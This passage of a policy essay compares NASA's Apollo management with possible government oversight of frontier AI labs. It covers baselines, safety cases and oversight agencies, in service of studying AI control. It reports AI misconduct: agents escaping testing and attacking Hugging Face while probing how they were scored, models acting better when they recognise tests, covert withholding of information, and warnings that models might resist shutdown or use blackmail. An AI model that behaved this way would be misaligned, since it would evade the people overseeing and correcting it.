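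OpenAI's agreement had the same ceiling. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The ceiling is less than 1 percent of either company's revenue, though the two have calculated revenue differently, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

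A program on Apollo's scale would spend far more. At Chessen and Martell's figure of 0.4 percent of the economy's output, it would cost at least $120 billion a year, since American output is above $30 trillion. But Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it for AI.

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
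| Contract ceiling and Anthropic's revenue, mid-2025 | $0.1 billion ÷ $2.32 billion | 4.3 percent |
| Contract ceiling and Anthropic's revenue, October 2026 | $0.1 billion ÷ $81 billion | 0.12 percent |
| Contract ceiling and OpenAI's revenue, November 2026 | $0.1 billion ÷ $50 billion | 0.2 percent |
| Apollo-sized program and four companies' capital spending | $120 billion ÷ $725 billion | 17 percent |
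| Government's share of Anthropic's sales if it spent the whole program there | $120 billion ÷ ($120 billion + $81 billion) | 60 percent |

Even in the extreme case in the last row, Anthropic would depend less on the government than the aircraft companies did in 1958. Beech was at the low end, with 67 percent of its sales going to the military. To match that share, the government would have to buy about $164 billion a year from Anthropic, assuming the other customers stayed. A lab that made 60 percent of its sales to the government would probably still be very attentive to it. A state willing to spend on Apollo's scale could therefore buy a lot of influence over one lab, but it would have no money left for the others.

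Anthropic's private sales also come from many buyers. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It could evidently wait out a contract dispute.

Anthropic might not be able to wait out a ban on selling its models. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This works out to over $100 billion a year, more than its current sales. A company with such bills can do without the Pentagon's business but not without its other customers. The government therefore has more power over a lab by restricting the lab's sales than by being its customer.

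### What a baseline for a model could contain

NASA often wrote its specifications late, but its engineers could set a maximum weight for the lunar module and weigh it to check. Nobody can write a comparable specification for an AGI, because a lab learns much of what a model can do only after training it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise a model's developers, and that researchers poorly understand how performance depends on the computing power used in training. A government could specify how much computing power a lab may use and which tests a model must pass, but it would not know what else the model could do.

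Once a model exists, a board could set a baseline for it. No agency has written one for a frontier model, but it would probably need at least these parts:

| Part | What the baseline would record | What an inspector could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The documents and exercises used in training | Whether the lab added or removed anything |
| Code | The training program and its settings | Whether the lab ran the approved version |
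| Weights | A digital fingerprint of the file | Whether the model in use is the approved one |
| Permissions | The tools, accounts and networks the model can reach | Whether anyone has widened its access |
| Intended behavior | The values and rules the lab trains the model to follow | Whether the text has changed, but not whether the model has adopted it |

The fingerprint is a short number that a computer calculates from the whole file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one weight. In this respect a model is easier to control than a spacecraft, because an inspector could compare two fingerprints in seconds. NASA's records for the command module that burned lacked 22 engineering orders, and finding such gaps required people to work from drawings.

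The harder part is judging a change before anyone makes it. An engineer who raises the voltage of a power supply can list the components that draw on it, but a lab that adds training data can't list the behaviors that the data will affect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave alarming answers, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity, about 20 percent of the time. A change board would probably have sent a proposal for this training to experts on code, who would have had no reason to consult anyone else.

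Training also changes the weights constantly, so a board could not approve each change. It could approve the data and the method beforehand, then have people examine copies of the model that the lab saves during training. The board would control the training run as a whole, much as NASA controlled a whole rocket stage and left the parts inside to the company.

Labs write down what they want a model's goals to be. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution as examples of documents that describe the principles a lab trains its model to follow. They want Congress to require more openness about these documents, which would give outsiders a standard for judging a model's behavior. But inspectors can't read a model's goals from its weights and check them against the document, as Apollo's inspectors could check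 a hatch against its drawing.

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect or fix. Just as NASA's change directives covered production tools, a model's baseline should record which earlier models wrote its code or produced its training data.

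NASA could also divide Apollo among companies, because a rocket stage and a lander meet at a known set of bolts and connectors. A lab trains a model as a whole, so the government could not hire one company to supply the model's reasoning and another its honesty. It could divide the work around the model, such as chips, data centers, security and the environments in which the model runs. Interface documents would be useful there. For example, one could list every outside address that a training run may contact, and neither the lab nor the data center's operator could change the list alone.

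### Tests that can cause damage

NASA's engineers deliberately abused their hardware to test it. Johnson recounts that von Braun's engineers set off small bombs in the exhaust of the Saturn's engines to find out whether the engines could recover from unstable combustion. AI testers do something similar when they give a model a task that is easiest to finish by cheating.

The failure of an uncrewed Saturn V would have cost NASA the rocket and its spacecraft, together about $180 million for the first flight. The launch site faced the ocean, and ground stations could signal a rocket to destroy itself. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and damaged another company's property when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could have shut them down only once it knew they had escaped, and it took more than a week to connect them with the attack. Launch crews can see within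 seconds that a rocket has left its path. Even a prompt shutdown would not have stopped a model that had already copied its weights to computers elsewhere.

Mueller's argument for all-up testing, which used live stages instead of dummies, also counts against testing AI models on an imitation internet, since a model may act differently on real websites with real people behind them. But connecting the model to the real internet to get a better result also gives it a way to do harm. Mueller accepted a higher chance of failure in return for more information, and he could do so because the damage from a failure was limited. The potential damage is not limited in this way when a capable agent has access to outside networks.

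### Models that recognize tests

An inspector's presence does not affect how smoothly a rocket engine burns, but several studies suggest that an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and records of model use from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests. The score was how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

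In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this belief by itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

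By 2026, models' suspicion that they were being tested was interfering with inspections. According to Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research examined early versions of the model before release but declined to give a formal assessment. The model commented so often that it might be in a test that Apollo Research thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem to have known that they were being scored, since they were trying to find out how.

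An inspector uses a test to predict how a model will behave in use, and that prediction is weaker if the model can tell the two apart. A model's mention of a test doesn't prove that it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, because models are trained on a great deal of text about AI tests and may mention them for that reason alone.

NASA had a milder version of this problem with the Saturn V's igniter lines, which passed ground tests but failed when engineers repeated the tests in a vacuum. AI testers can also make their tests more realistic, or watch models during ordinary use. But a more capable model may be better at detecting the remaining differences between tests and ordinary use, so testers may have to keep improving their methods just to keep their results as reliable as they are now.

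### Safety cases and flight readiness reviews

At a flight readiness review, NASA's managers judged one finished vehicle for one mission. A lab could hold a similar review before it releases a model or its own staff start using it in their work, because by then the model has fixed weights that people have tested.

A review before training begins is different, because the model does not exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse still wants a safety case at that point, partly because a model could do serious harm before anyone releases it. Thieves could steal it, its developers could misuse it, or it could copy itself out during training. Since nobody can examine the finished model, the argument that training is safe has to rest mostly on containment. A lab might claim that:

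- smaller training runs indicate roughly what the new model will be able to do
- the model could not get out even if it turned out more capable than that
- the staff would notice an attempt and stop the run in time

Outsiders could check the second claim by attacking the test environment, and the third by holding drills. The first claim is weaker because new abilities have often surprised developers.

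Reviewers would also have to be careful when combining evidence about separate barriers. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Von Braun's engineers multiplied reliability figures this way for the parts of the Saturn V. But barriers around an AI model are less likely than rocket parts to fail independently, because a model clever enough to get past the first may well have the skill to get past the others. The real chance of escape could therefore be much closer to one in ten.

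Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that labs report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop. For example, a lab might have to report when a model succeeds in 10 percent of simulated break-ins and pause at 40 percent. If the rate rose from 5 to 15, 30 and then 45 percent in successive tests, the project's leaders would get two warnings before the pause, but they would get none if it jumped from 5 to 60 percent. She thinks such jumps are possible and wants cautious thresholds while testing methods are still immature.

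There is some evidence that labs can stop at a gate before training. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But the company made that decision itself. It also acknowledged in its filing that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down further only if the whole industry does. A government board could give every lab the same minimum time for review, which would remove the worry about losing ground to domestic competitors, but not to foreign ones.

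Board members would also need to understand what they read. Even competent reviewers missed the danger before the Apollo 1 fire, and less knowledgeable reviewers would have been no better able to spot it.

### The government's AI staff

The main federal body for testing frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million an hour, so CAISSI's annual budget would have covered about five hours of that spending.

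An Apollo-sized AI program that followed NASA's 10 percent rule would spend $12 billion a year on in-house expertise and checking, or 1,200 times CAISI's budget. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because CAISI does not run a program on that scale and the government has other people who know about AI at the Energy Department's laboratories and the intelligence agencies. But it is hard to see how CAISI's present staff could supervise several frontier labs at once.

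The center is also unsettled. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center then stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the White House planned to bring over three of the center's senior officials because it had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department.

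Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political influence on CAISI's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money and attention. Apollo's history offers some support for the second view, since NASA's managers accomplished more after Webb strengthened headquarters in 1963. But Mueller left thousands of engineers in place at NASA's centers when he took control of their programs, whereas CAISI has far fewer people to spare.

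The government can hire help, as NASA did. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem under a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Rival labs could object to Scale's tie to a competitor, much as Boeing and Douglas objected to General Electric.

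### A neutral integrator

The Air Force avoided this problem by barring Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missiles it supervised. A government could try the same with AI by hiring an organization to coordinate the labs' security, testing and computing while forbidding it to develop frontier models.

An organization that studies AI labs' systems but is banned from competing with them could probably exist. METR and Redwood Research already study other companies' systems, and the labs would have less reason to fear them as rivals. Writing the ban would be harder, because von Braun's worry about engineers who never build anything also applies to people who never train a model. The ban would have to let staff train models for practice without letting the organization become a competitor.

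One possible rule would set the limit by computing power. President Biden's reporting order, since revoked, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The integrator could be allowed to train models with up to a hundredth of that, or 10²⁴ calculations, which would be enough for many experiments but not for a leading model. The limit would need regular revision because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power.

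Staffing might be the larger difficulty. Ramo-Wooldridge only had to outbid the civil service for scientists, but an AI integrator would have to compete with labs that pay partly in shares. Its employees would also learn a great deal that would be useful to the labs. The government could make employees wait a year or two before joining a lab, though this would deter some good candidates.

The integrator would need authority as well as neutrality. Bellcomm could limit itself to giving advice because NASA headquarters had the power to act on it. If the labs did not have to follow anyone's directions, they could ignore advice that was expensive to carry out.

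### NASA's methods without its power

European governments tried something close to this in the 1960s, through the European Space Vehicle Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). Britain offered Blue Streak, a missile it no longer wanted as a weapon, as the first stage of a European rocket. It wanted to recover some of its investment and hoped to get into the Common Market. France built the second stage, West Germany built the third, and other members supplied the test satellite and the ground equipment.

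The organization's secretariat was responsible for making the pieces work together but could not award contracts or direct the engineering. Each government wanted to learn about the others' technology while protecting its own, so the members gave the secretariat as little access as possible to the data it needed. Within a year they recognized the interface problem and formed an industrial group to solve it, but the group could not make the members communicate well enough.

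When the Germans and Italians first tried to connect their parts of the Europa I rocket, the joining rings had different diameters. One flight failed because of electrical interactions between the British and French stages at separation. Every flight that combined stages failed, and all but one of those failures were caused by interface problems. The fourth failure in a row came on July 3, 1969, less than three weeks before the first Moon landing.

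ELDO borrowed some of NASA's methods, but Johnson writes that it adopted them haphazardly and lacked the authority to apply even those consistently. For these reasons, and because it had to satisfy seven governments, ELDO is not a clean test of good methods without power. Its successor, the European Space Agency, also borrowed heavily from NASA and its contractors, and Johnson describes it as highly successful, so the methods themselves were probably not the problem.

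AI labs in a joint national project, much like ELDO's members, would each want to see their rivals' methods and hide their own. Fist and colleagues note that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside the companies, which have no duty to disclose most of it. A federal office could write interface documents and schedule reviews for such a project, but without contracts or a law behind it, it would have as little authority as ELDO's secretariat. The White House task force is close to that position now, since it can mainly make recommendations.

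### Computing power, security and release

Supporters of state direction can reply that the government can control what matters without managing research. Computing power, security and model releases are easier to supervise than model design. An official can count chips, for example, without knowing how a neural network works.

The labs' physical needs make this plausible. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, Anthropic told investors that if it lost one large data center, the others it uses might not be able to make up for the loss, and that it depends on advanced chips whose production is concentrated in Taiwan. The Commerce Department also restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models until late June 2026. Washington has thus already limited where a lab could sell, without owning it or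 directing its researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests going further by developing controls built into chips, which could help countries verify that others were keeping an agreement.

Security is probably the easiest of the three controls to carry over, because the labs want it too. Anthropic warned investors that spies might get jobs there under false identities, and the government knows more about catching spies than any AI company does.

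These controls would let a government slow or stop a lab, but officials would still need another way to judge when stopping it was necessary and whether it had fixed a problem. A limit on computing power also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If researchers tripled the efficiency of their methods every year, a lab could do nine times as much with the same chips after two years.

Control over release also has a gap, because labs use their most capable models internally before releasing them. The FRONTIER Act would partly close this gap by requiring developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CAISSI is part of that department, so the few experts CAISSI has left might have to read the reports.

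### NASA's own shortage of expertise

The other strong reply is that NASA was not ready either, and had to borrow its management methods and many of its managers from the Air Force. In his foreword to Levine's history, Webb adds that NASA used the Defense Department extensively to manage contracts and launches. He also thought NASA could not have succeeded without adapting to continuous change. An AI program could presumably start with a small staff and learn as it went.

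Webb's account also suggests that a program need not control everything. He says he and his deputies gave NASA's centers and their industrial partners as much discretion as the agency's missions allowed. An AI program could give labs similar freedom in their research if it firmly controlled a few decisions, such as when a training run may start and what a model may connect to.

NASA lacked managers far more than it lacked engineers, and the Air Force had already spent nearly ten years learning to manage missile contractors. No government agency has comparable experience training frontier models. A new AI program would have to borrow most of its experts from the labs it was supposed to supervise, or from the small nonprofits that study them.

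The government would also have less time to learn than NASA did. NASA issued its configuration manual three years after Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. Fist and colleagues report that AI's capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If those rates held for three years, capabilities would grow about 35-fold in software development and nearly 150-fold in cybersecurity. These trends may well slow, and a doubling on a test does not mean that a model is twice as useful. Even so, a government that expects to need several hundred experts would do better to start hiring them before it has a program for them to run.
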